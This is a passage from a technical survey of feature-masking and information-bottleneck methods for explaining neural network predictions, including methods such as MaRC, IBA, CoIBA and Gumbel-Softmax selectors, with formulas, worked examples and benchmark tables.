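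Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, using 200 reviews in which people had marked the supporting passages. MaRC's word-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall against those marks, was 0.473, compared with 0.436 for the best of the other methods for explaining a trained model. Without the term for the remaining words, MaRC's score fell to 0.396. On 500 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels lowered a ResNet-101 network's class probability by an average of 0.196 with MaRC and 0.260 with Fong and Vedaldi's method.

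The 2023 comparison left out specialised rationale models, which train a selector and a predictor together. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) added them and a second dataset of abstracts from invasion biology. The scores below are averages over many cut-offs, so they differ from the 2023 figures. "Words" measures word-by-word agreement with human annotators, and "passages" measures the overlap between whole passages.

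| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, passages | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.404 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.219 |
| Two-player model | 0.449 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.085 |
| Three-player model | 0.422 | 0.089 | 0.296 | 0.080 |
| CAR | 0.364 | 0.078 | 0.281 | 0.184 |
| A2R | 0.433 | 0.111 | 0.287 | 0.084 |
| Network trained on MaRC's masks | 0.460 | 0.126 | 0.359 | 0.174 |

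The two-player model is the basic selector and predictor, and the next three rows are variants of it. On the reviews, three of these four specialised models matched the annotators' words better than MaRC did. MaRC matched whole passages better on both datasets, and it matched words in the abstracts better than all four. It also leaves the classifier's performance intact. The ordinary review classifier had an F1 score of 0.965, compared with 0.930 to 0.955 for the two-player, three-player and A2R models. However, agreement with annotators does not make an explanation faithful, because a classifier may rely on words that no annotator would mark.

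### Training one network to produce the masks

MaRC takes two to three minutes for a text and about one minute for an image. It is faster to use a trained explainer, a selector that learns to produce masks for a frozen model. Training may also bring the masks closer to human annotations. The network in the last row of the table learned only from MaRC's masks, yet it agreed with the annotators' words better than MaRC did. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to reduced overfitting, because a quirk that helps the mask on one text rarely helps on others.

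Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, trained explainers for models of images, text and molecules. A film review classifier's accuracy was 84.7% on full reviews and 81.8% on masked ones. For a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve, masking slightly reduced the error, from 0.846 to 0.831, so it did more than preserve the model's original output. The mask values for molecules had no upper limit, so this explainer could amplify parts of the input as well as hide them.

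LTX combines an explainer with a short search on each image. It comes from a second paper titled *Learning to Explain*, by Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), and is separate from the L2X method of Chen and colleagues. The explainer starts as a copy of the explained model, with a new output layer that gives each image patch a mask value. The masked image is m × x + (1 − m) × z, where z is a single replacement value that LTX learns during training. The loss has two parts:

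−log f_c(masked image) + 30 × size penalty

The size penalty is based on −log(1 − m), which is zero for a hidden patch and grows as more of the patch becomes visible. Barkan and colleagues also describe optional terms for smoothness and for the prediction from the hidden region, but did not use them in their experiments.

LTX first trains its explainer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each new image, it then adjusts the explainer for at most 25 steps, and keeps the original mask if this brings no improvement. Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300 steps, and the fixed-area method takes 1,600 for each area. But each LTX step requires more computation, because the gradient passes through the explainer as well as the frozen model. Barkan and colleagues report no running times, so the actual speed-up is unclear.

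LTX was evaluated by blacking out pixels in order of importance and recording when the predicted class changed. On a vision transformer, when the least important pixels were removed first, LTX scored 64.83 and the best of six gradient- and attention-based methods scored 54.61 (higher is better). When the most important pixels were removed first, the figures were 11.19 and 17.03 (lower is better). LTX also led on most measures for ResNet-101, although Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, did slightly better on an insertion test (51.50 to 50.52).

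The experiment favours LTX in two ways. While adjusting to each image, LTX keeps the version that scores best on the blackout test itself, which the other methods cannot do. The comparison also omits methods that optimise a separate mask for each image, so it does not show whether LTX matches the quality of a full search.

### Several different sets can suffice

A successful search finds one set of features that preserves the prediction under one replacement rule, but other sets may preserve it equally well. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "Tastes" and "good" are sufficient for a prediction, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing".

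*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divides each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid and runs a beam search, which extends several promising sets of patches in parallel. A set is sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the model's original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set covering no more than 20% of the pixels. About 30% had more than one sufficient set, even when any two sets could share at most one patch. Beam search did better than mask optimisation at this coarse resolution.

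The sufficient input subsets (SIS) method searches for several sets but can miss some, because the sets it returns have no features in common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* points out that SIS would miss the second pair in the example above because "Tastes" is already in the first.

Redundancy also affects how to interpret a mask from a single search. In an image of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and hide the rest, although the hidden ones may be just as good evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues ran it with five random seeds and measured the overlap between masks as their shared area divided by the total area they cover together. The overlap was about 0.62 between masks for the same vision transformer, but only 0.13 between masks for that network and a convolutional one. They conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. But every run starts from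 the same uniform mask, and the seeds change only the random distortions. Similar masks across seeds therefore do not rule out other sufficient regions, including some that both networks could use.

The result also holds only for the replacement rule used. In the three-feature example, filling x3 with zero made x2 appear sufficient alone. Trędowicz and colleagues likewise describe their regions as sufficient only in combination with whatever fills the rest of the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) extends the definition to several replacement rules at once, which supports a broader claim than testing only one.

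### Turning a soft mask into a set

A soft mask can preserve a prediction that its thresholded version does not. Suppose an input has ten features that each contribute 1 unit of evidence, and a model outputs "yes" when the total is at least 4. A mask of 0.45 on every feature gives a total of 4.5, which preserves the output. Thresholding the mask at 0.5 hides all ten features and changes the output to "no", while thresholding it at 0.4 reveals the entire input and so doesn't narrow down which features are sufficient.

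Images have a similar problem because a faint pixel can still carry information. When the replacement is black, a mask value of 0.2 dims a region but keeps its pattern, which the network may still recognise. Someone who treats that region as hidden would overestimate how well the network performs using only the pixels with higher mask values.

Lowering the cut-off to show more pixels does not always solve the problem. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* shows a set of pixels that a classifier labels "ladybug". Adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt".

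The set therefore needs its own test after thresholding. Searches that work with definite sets from the start avoid this step. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses a version of SIS that hides pixels in batches, chosen using gradients, and requires the remaining pixels to keep the model's confidence above a threshold. This guarantees sufficiency under the chosen replacement, but the set may be larger than the one the slower, pixel-by-pixel version would find.

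## Limiting information with noise inside the network

A soft mask that only dims a pixel leaves its information intact, because a later layer can scale the value back up. Random noise is harder to reverse, because later layers don't receive the noise values they would need to subtract.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). IBA adds noise to one hidden layer of a trained network and searches for the noisiest setting that still gives the correct prediction. The areas that stay nearly free of noise form the explanation, and each area gets a score in bits. The network's weights never change, so the explanation is post hoc.

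The name refers to the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. The aim is to find an intermediate variable Z that shares as much information as possible with the label Y and as little as possible with the input X, by maximising

I[Y, Z] − β I[X, Z]

where I is the mutual information and β is the price of each bit taken from the input.

### Mixing signal and noise

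Let R be the output of the chosen layer, and call each number in it a unit. IBA passes the following mixture to the next layer in place of R:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here λ has a value between 0 and 1 for each unit, and ε is random noise. A unit with λ = 1 passes through unchanged, while a unit with λ = 0 becomes pure noise. So λ is a soft mask on the hidden layer, with noise as the replacement value.

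The noise comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the unit has across many images. This keeps a fully hidden unit within the range that later layers normally receive. Partly hidden units match the original distribution less well. If λ is 0.5 on every image, the variance of Z is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 times the original. Schulz and colleagues point out that the mean can also shift, because λ and R both depend on the image.

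To find λ, IBA minimises

cross-entropy + β × information

The cross-entropy is the negative log of the probability that the noisy network assigns to the target class. The information term estimates how much information Z still contains about R.

### The cost of one unit

For a single unit, let r be the number of standard deviations by which its activation differs from its mean. On this scale the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so Z has mean λr and variance (1 − λ)². IBA measures the KL divergence between this distribution and pure noise:

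½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln(1 − λ)² ]

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The documentation for IBA, the method's Python library, describes the same conversion for the heatmaps. The table shows the information in bits for an average activation (r = 0) and a high one (r = 2).

| λ | r = 0 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
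| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 9.35 |

Even an average activation transmits some bits of information, because it indicates to the next layer that the unit is close to its mean. The number of bits grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since a real number without noise can carry any number of digits. It therefore depends heavily on how much noise the search has added, and only partly on the activation itself.

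### Why the estimate is too high on average

The exact mutual information is

I[R, Z] = average over R of D( P(Z|R) || P(Z) )

where P(Z) is the distribution of Z over all images. Computing P(Z) would require an integral over every possible output of the layer, so IBA substitutes Q(Z), a normal distribution with the layer's mean and variance. To see the effect of this substitution, split the logarithm inside the divergence:

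log( p(z|r) / p(z) ) = log( p(z|r) / q(z) ) − log( p(z) / q(z) )

Averaging both sides over r and z gives

I[R, Z] = average of D( P(Z|R) || Q(Z) ) − D( P(Z) || Q(Z) )

IBA keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which is the KL divergence between P(Z) and Q(Z). A KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate is at least as large as the true value, and the difference is the dropped term.

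Suppose r follows a standard normal distribution and λ is always 0.5. Signal and noise are then equally strong, and the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. IBA's estimate is 0.64 bits. The estimate is too high because Q has a variance of 1, while Z has a variance of 0.5.

Q(Z) also assumes that each unit is normally distributed and independent of the others. Schulz and colleagues defend the normality assumption because the outputs of linear and convolutional layers tend to be roughly normal, but they accept that the units are generally not independent. When units share information, IBA counts the shared part more than once. For example, if two units are exact copies, each with λ = 0.5 and its own noise, IBA estimates 1.28 bits, while the true value is 0.79 bits.

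The estimate is an upper bound only on the average over images. In the single-unit example, an activation of r = 2 contributes 1.58 bits to the true average, but IBA's estimate for it is 1.18 bits. A heatmap for one image is therefore not strictly an upper bound at every location, although Schulz and colleagues describe it as one.

### Two ways of setting the noise

The Per-Sample Bottleneck searches for a separate mask for each image:

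1. Set every λ to about 0.993, so that the network behaves almost normally at first.
2. Make ten copies of the image and add different noise to each.
3. Compute the loss and adjust λ with one step of Adam, a standard version of gradient descent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten adjustments, which takes 100 noisy runs in total.
5. At each location, add up the bits over all channels, then enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

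Some layers skip positions as they move across the image, which can give the mask a grid pattern. IBA prevents this by blurring λ during the search.

The Readout Bottleneck trains a second network to predict the mask. The image first passes through the original network without noise. The readout network takes the outputs of several layers, resized to a common grid, and combines them into a value of λ for every unit. The image then passes through the original network again with the noise added. Once trained, the readout network produces a mask without a separate search for each image. But Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-sample version, which performed better in their tests and needs only the mean and variance of the layer.

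### The price of information and the choice of layer

The information term is a sum over all k units, so Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k. With β = 10/k, the penalty is ten times the average information per unit. The table shows the effect on ResNet-50, whose accuracy without noise is 76.0%.

| β | Per-sample: information per unit | Per-sample: accuracy | Readout: information per unit | Readout: accuracy |
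|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

A larger penalty on information removes more of it, and at a penalty weight of 100/k the network also loses most of its correct predictions. At 1000/k the heatmap is uniform and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

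With moderate values of β, the per-sample version is far more accurate than the original network. Schulz and colleagues explain that the mask removes evidence against the correct class. The search can do this because its loss includes the correct label, whereas the readout network has to predict a mask from the image alone. At β = 10/k, the noise must have corrected the network's answer on about a fifth of the images. For those images, the heatmap shows evidence the network could have used to reach the right answer, but does not explain the wrong answer it gave. Using the network's own prediction as the target would avoid this.

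IBA's scores measure information about a layer's activations, and most of that information is unrelated to the class. The layer used in ResNet-50 has 28 × 28 locations and 512 channels, or about 400,000 units. An average of 0.098 bits per unit adds up to tens of thousands of bits, although ten bits are enough to identify one of ImageNet's thousand classes. IBA also overestimates the information by an amount that depends on how strongly a layer's units are correlated. Comparisons within one layer are therefore safer than comparisons between networks, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models, inputs and regions.

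Adding noise at a late layer gives a blurry heatmap, because the layer's coarse grid has to be enlarged. Each location in that grid has also already mixed information from a wide area of the image. Early layers give sharper maps, but the normal approximation is less accurate there. Schulz and colleagues chose layers in the middle of both networks.

### Tests against ten other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older and simpler convolutional network. In the degradation test, they replaced square tiles of each image with a constant, once starting with the most relevant tiles and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting class-probability curves. For the bounding-box test, they used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covered less than a third of the image. For a box of n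 pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lay inside it.

The table gives the results for IBA (with β = 10/k) and some of the other methods. The degradation scores are for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels. Higher values are better throughout.

| Method | ResNet-50, degradation | VGG-16, degradation | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
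| Covering 14 × 14 patches | 0.231 | 0.404 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, per-sample | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The per-sample version led the box test by a wide margin on both networks. Its lead in the degradation test was small, and Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better on ResNet-50 with these tiles. A third test hid random groups of tiles and measured how well the total score of the hidden tiles predicted the fall in the class score. The per-sample version gave the best predictions on both networks when the test hid more than 2% of the pixels.

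The degradation comparison favours IBA somewhat, because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on that test but used the published settings for the other methods. Constant tiles can also cause missingness bias. The box test assumes that the network relies on the object, but Schulz and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a locomotive by the tracks.

Schulz and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps depend on the network's weights. For IBA, randomising only the last layer lowered the similarity between old and new heatmaps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. Two of the other methods, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave similar maps even after much of the network was random, so their maps cannot faithfully explain what the network learned.

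### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues state that if an area scores zero bits, its information is not necessary for the network's prediction. A unit scores zero bits only when λ = 0, so later layers received pure noise from that area and the network still predicted the class. This argument does not depend on the assumptions of normality or independence. It also applies to all the zero-scoring areas together, because they all contained noise in the same run.

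However, the guarantee applies only if the noisy network predicts the class. At β = 100/k, the per-sample version failed to do so on more than half of the images, so low scores on those images don't show which areas the prediction needed.

The score must also be exactly zero, but the search never reaches zero because it computes λ with the sigmoid function. At λ = 0.1, a unit's score averages only about 0.02 bits, but over 400,000 units this adds up to nearly 9,000 bits. Areas that look empty on a heatmap could therefore still influence the prediction. A user can check this by setting the low values of λ to exactly zero and running the network again, just as a soft mask on the input needs a new test after thresholding.

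Schulz and colleagues say that information from an area assigned exactly zero bits "might still be used when no noise is added". Program A from the three-feature example reads x3 on every run. But when x1 and x2 agree, replacing x3 with noise never changes the output, so a mask that keeps x1 and x2 gives x3 zero bits. The guarantee is correct, but it covers only whether the kept features are sufficient for the output, not which features the program used.

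Like other preservation searches, IBA may also add noise to evidence that is merely redundant. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, address this with Inverse IBA, which plays the deletion game with noise. It minimises

β × information in the selected area − cross-entropy when noise replaces that area

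In one chest X-ray, experts gave several lung regions the highest severity score of 3. IBA highlighted two of them as sufficient for predicting that score, while Inverse IBA highlighted all of them, plus a region with a score of 1. For the networks that predict severity, Inverse IBA's maps matched the relevant regions better than IBA's. On a second collection of X-rays, where experts drew boxes around signs of disease, Inverse IBA's average overlap with the boxes (0.088) was lower than IBA's (0.114). Combining the maps from three layers and keeping only the areas highlighted in all three raised the average overlap to 0.189.

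### Moving the noise to the input

A bottleneck on the input would give a score to each pixel without enlarging a coarse map. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show why just moving IBA to the input does not work. In a photograph of a broom, IBA highlighted the broom when the noise was in a deep layer of VGG-16. As they moved the noise towards the input, the overestimate grew, the search removed too much, and the broom faded from the map. An overestimate can distort the choice of which features to keep, although it does not weaken the guarantee for zero scores.

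Their method, InputIBA, has three steps:

1. Run ordinary IBA on a deep layer, where the normal approximation is more accurate.
2. Find a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer. This step trains a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish the two distributions.
3. Search for a final mask on the input, using the mask from step 2 as the starting assumption about which pixels carry information.

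If λ_G is a pixel's value in the mask from step 2 and Λ its value in the final mask, the cost of the pixel is

ln( (1 − λ_GΛ) / (1 − Λ) ) + [ (1 − Λ)² + r²(Λ − λ_GΛ)² ] / [ 2(1 − λ_GΛ)² ] − ½

When λ_G is 0, this is the same as IBA's formula, which gives 1.18 bits for a pixel with Λ = 0.5 and r = 2. The value falls to 0.50 bits when λ_G = 0.5 and to zero when λ_G = 1. The formula assigns few bits to keeping pixels that step 2 has already selected, so a value of zero no longer means that the prediction can do without a pixel. InputIBA therefore presents the final mask as the explanation instead of the bits.

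InputIBA also works with networks whose hidden layers do not correspond to positions in an image. On a film-review classifier that reads words in sequence, it highlighted relevant words, while ordinary IBA's scores, copied from a hidden layer, did not match the words well.

### Text and vision transformers

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, so IBA can add up the bits for each token. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA after the ninth layer of BERT in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They then removed the highest-scoring 11% of the tokens from each text and ran the original model without noise. The table shows how far the probability of the target class fell, and a larger fall indicates a better explanation. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

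| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI sentence pairs, matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI sentence pairs, mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| RTE sentence pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| AG News articles | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

IBA did best on every dataset except the news articles, where removing a few tokens had little effect with any method. On the film reviews, adding noise after layer 1, 8 or 9 gave better explanations than adding it after other layers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tokens are still distinct at layer 1, and that layers 8 and 9 contain most of the information for the prediction. But by layers 8 and 9, each token's representation also contains information from other tokens, so a high score may not be due to the word at that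 position.

The choice of layer is also a problem in vision transformers. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that IBA's maps for the same image differed more the farther apart the layers were. In an image of a tennis player, an early layer highlighted the person holding the racket, and deeper layers increasingly highlighted the racket alone. No layer gave the best explanation for most images, so there was no obvious rule for choosing one.

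CoIBA adds noise to several layers at once and uses one λ per image patch across all of them. A separate penalty for each layer would be difficult to tune, so CoIBA penalizes only the information that passes the first noisy layer. This is enough because later layers cannot recover what the noise has destroyed. On ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, the deletion score fell from 17.23 with IBA to 13.01 with CoIBA (lower is better), and the insertion score rose from 59.06 to 62.58 (higher is better). CoIBA had the best scores on all ten transformers in this test.

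Hong and colleagues state that the activations CoIBA discards are unnecessary in every layer with noise. This follows from the shared mask, since a patch with λ = 0 is pure noise in all of those layers during the same run, so the network cannot recover the patch's own signal at a later noisy layer. But in ViT-B the noise starts only at the fourth layer, and earlier layers may already have copied information from the patch into other patches. CoIBA also has the same limits as IBA, including the difference between what the network needs and what it uses.

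### Image-text models

CLIP is a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and measures how well they match by the cosine similarity of the two lists. There is no class label to preserve. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, therefore use the embedding of the caption as the target when they add noise to the image, and the embedding of the image when they add noise to the caption. Their method, M2IB, maximises

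cosine similarity − β × information

It measures information against a standard normal distribution instead of one with the layer's mean and variance, so units hidden by noise may have values less typical of the layer than in IBA.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, list several weaknesses of this approach. The random noise makes results vary between runs, the map depends strongly on β, and a score in bits cannot show that a feature counts against a match. Their alternative, NIB, multiplies the whole layer z by a single number λ and lets the noise shrink to zero. As λ rises from 0 to 1, NIB adds up each unit's contribution to the similarity s:

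score of unit i = z_i × ∫₀¹ ∂s(λz)/∂z_i dλ

These scores can be negative, do not vary between runs and need no β. They sum to the similarity with the layer intact minus the similarity with the layer set to zero. The formula is that of integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zero as the blank input.

Without noise, however, the bottleneck no longer restricts information. Any λ above zero only rescales the layer, and dividing by λ recovers it exactly. The theorem behind NIB compares upper bounds on the information at different values of λ, but these bounds grow without limit as the noise disappears. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in models that take several kinds of input, describes NIB's total score as provably equal to the mutual information lost. In practice, Zhu and colleagues compute the change in cosine similarity as a substitute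 for mutual information. IBA's guarantee for areas with zero bits does not apply to NIB, because NIB never tests whether the model can do without those areas.

The results for NIB also vary between studies. A common test keeps only the highest-scoring features and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A smaller fall indicates a better explanation. For captions from the Conceptual Captions collection, Zhu and colleagues report 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, report 1.13 for NIB and 0.90 for M2IB on a sample from the same collection, so M2IB does better there. The choice of layer may be one reason, since NIB's figure in Zhu and colleagues' tests was 1.28 at the third layer and 0.27 at the ninth.

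Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, about captions that do not describe the image. M2IB and NIB still produce a map for these pairs because their objectives treat the caption as a reliable target. TIB adds a small network that predicts how unreliable each pair is. When the predicted unreliability is high, TIB gives the match less weight in the loss and adds more noise to the hidden units. When the caption is unrelated to the image, the map is mostly empty.

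To test this, Huang and colleagues compared maps with the marked objects in RefCOCO, a collection of images with descriptions of particular objects. On correct captions, the overlap was 16.26 with TIB, 14.20 with M2IB and 11.96 with NIB, on a scale from 0 to 100. On captions they had altered, it was 11.83, 8.73 and 7.08, respectively. Even the best maps therefore covered the objects poorly.

An empty map is a useful warning about a bad caption but less useful for explaining the model. CLIP also computes a similarity score for a mismatched pair, and part of the image may have raised that score. If TIB suppresses that part because the pair looks unreliable, the map hides a mistake that an auditor might want to find. The empty areas also do not show that CLIP could have produced the same score without them.

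All of these methods add noise to models that were trained without it. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead describes a vision transformer trained from the start with noise bottlenecks on its attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information. The network learns to make its predictions within this limit, so the model is explained under the same conditions in which it operates.

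## How a trainable masking module is built

The methods so far mostly look for a mask or a level of noise after the network is trained. A masking module instead trains both a selector and a predictor, so the predictor learns to work with masked inputs.

Such a module has five parts:

1. The selector receives the whole input and outputs one score per feature, a_1 to a_d.
2. A mask step turns the scores into mask values, for example by showing feature j with probability p_j = sigmoid(a_j).
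3. The masking operation combines the input x with replacement values r: z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r.
4. The predictor receives z, and in some designs also the mask m, and outputs a probability for each label.
5. A size term R(m), such as the number of features shown, keeps the mask small.

Jethani and colleagues show that L2X and INVASE, the two classic designs, share one objective. Both maximise the average of

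log q(y | z) − λR(m)

where q is the predictor's probability for the label y and λ is the price of size. L2X limits the size directly instead of charging for it. The label can come from the data or from a trained model that the module has to explain. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) treats the replacement rule as a separate component in this objective, so a designer can exchange zeros for random draws and leave the rest as it is.

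One training step looks like this:

```
x, y = next batch of inputs and labels
a = selector(x)                  # one score per feature
m = draw_mask(a)                 # 0 or 1 for each feature
z = m * x + (1 - m) * r          # r holds the replacement values
q = predictor(z, m)              # a probability for each label
loss = -log(q[y]) + lam * sum(m)
update the predictor             # ordinary gradient
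update the selector              # needs a gradient estimator
```

### Why a choice of 0 or 1 blocks the gradient

If the module shows a feature whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p, a tiny change in p almost never changes the mask. The derivative of the mask with respect to p is therefore zero, except at the jump from 0 to 1, where it is undefined. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, multiplies derivatives from one layer to the next, so the gradient that reaches the selector through the mask is also zero, and the selector can't learn from the loss.

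The average loss over many draws does change smoothly with p. For a single feature, write f(0) for the loss when it is hidden and f(1) for the loss when it is shown. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the feature's score is

(f(1) − f(0)) × p(1 − p)

If the loss is 5 with the feature hidden and 4 with it shown, and p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.25, so gradient descent raises the score. But computing the exact average takes one predictor run for each of the 2^d possible masks of d features. With 11 features, that is 2,048 runs per input at every step.

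Practical methods estimate the gradient from one or a few masks. An estimator is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient, and its variance measures how much the estimate changes from draw to draw.

### Score-function gradients

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, multiplies the loss of the drawn mask by the gradient of that mask's log probability:

f(m) × ∇ log P(m)

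When the module draws each entry independently, the second factor for the score of feature j is m_j − p_j. The estimator is unbiased and uses only the value of the loss, so it works even if the predictor has no usable derivative.

Its weakness is high variance. In the example, a draw that shows the feature gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and a draw that hides it gives 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5. The average is the true gradient, −0.25, but half of the draws have the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 8,100 draws.

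Subtracting a baseline b from the loss greatly reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. If b does not depend on the drawn mask, the average stays the same, because m_j − p_j averages to zero. With b = 4.5, both draws in the example give −0.25. In real modules the estimates still vary, because the draws for all the other features also affect the loss. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

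### Gumbel-Softmax samples

A different approach makes the mask itself smooth. Suppose the selector gives each feature a probability π_i of being chosen, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To choose one feature at random, draw a number u_i between 0 and 1 for each, compute the noise g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), and take the feature with the largest value of ln π_i + g_i. This rule chooses each feature with exactly its probability π_i. The Gumbel-Softmax distribution, also known as the Concrete distribution, replaces "take the largest" with a soft version:

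m_i = exp((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / sum over j of exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ)

The randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the selector, so gradients can flow through π. The temperature τ sets how close the result is to a hard choice. The table shows one draw over three features.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random number u | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise g | 0.087 | 1.031 | 0.367 |
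| ln π + g | −0.606 | −0.173 | −1.243 |
| Mask at τ = 1 | 0.326 | 0.502 | 0.172 |
| Mask at τ = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.00002 |

The draw selects x2, although x1 had the highest probability. At a temperature of 1, the mask still passes a substantial part of every feature, while at 0.1 it passes almost only x2.

The lower temperature makes the gradient more erratic. The derivative of m_i with respect to ln π_i is m_i(1 − m_i)/τ, which for x2 is 0.25 at the higher temperature and 0.13 at the lower one. If two features had nearly tied, with mask values close to 0.5, the derivative at the lower temperature would have been about 2.5. Most draws at a low temperature therefore change the selector only slightly, but a few change it a lot.

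*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the gradient is unbiased for the loss with soft masks but biased for the loss with hard ones. Lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias and increase the variance. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training, but not all the way to zero.

### Straight-through gradients and REBAR

The straight-through estimator gives the predictor a hard mask but computes the selector's gradient as if the mask were soft. For a single on/off feature, it multiplies the loss's derivative at the sampled mask value by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the feature is on. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that such estimators tend to have low variance and evaluate the predictor only at hard masks, although the predictor must be differentiable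 there.

The straight-through estimate is biased because the slope of the loss at m = 0 or m = 1 can differ from the change in loss between them. Let the loss be 5 − m², which is again 5 when the feature is hidden and 4 when it is shown, and let p = 0.9. The true gradient is −1 × 0.09, or −0.09. The slope is 0 at m = 0 and −2 at m = 1, so the straight-through average is 0.9 × (−2) × 0.09, or −0.162, which is nearly twice as large.

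ReinMax is a newer estimator whose average uses the mean of the slopes at both ends, and in this example it gives exactly −0.09. However, its variance is higher than that of straight-through. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, trained a small generative model with discrete hidden units and measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They also describe the Gumbel-Rao estimator, which averages a Gumbel-Softmax gradient over several noise draws that all lead to the same hard choice. This lowers the variance without changing the average, but takes about three times as long.

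REBAR starts from the unbiased score-function estimator and subtracts a quantity that varies along with it. Let m be the hard mask, c the soft mask from the same noise, and c′ a soft mask from fresh noise that would have led to the same m. The estimate is

[f(m) − ηf(c′)] × ∇ log P(m) + η∇f(c) − η∇f(c′)

On average, the last two terms add back what the first bracket subtracts, so the result is unbiased for any weight η. In general, subtracting a quantity that has correlation ρ with the estimate, using the best weight, leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.9 would leave 19%. Each step requires three runs of the predictor. REAL-X, a later design that trains its predictor separately, uses REBAR to train its selector.

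Jang and colleagues compared several estimators on two tasks, filling in the lower half of a handwritten digit and generating handwritten digits. The networks had either 200 on/off hidden units or 20 units that each took one of ten values. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better.

| Estimator | Completion, on/off | Completion, ten options | Generation, on/off | Generation, ten options |
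|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | 72.0 | 73.1 | 112.2 | 110.6 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 61.8 | 116.0 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 58.5 | 59.0 | 105.0 | 101.5 |
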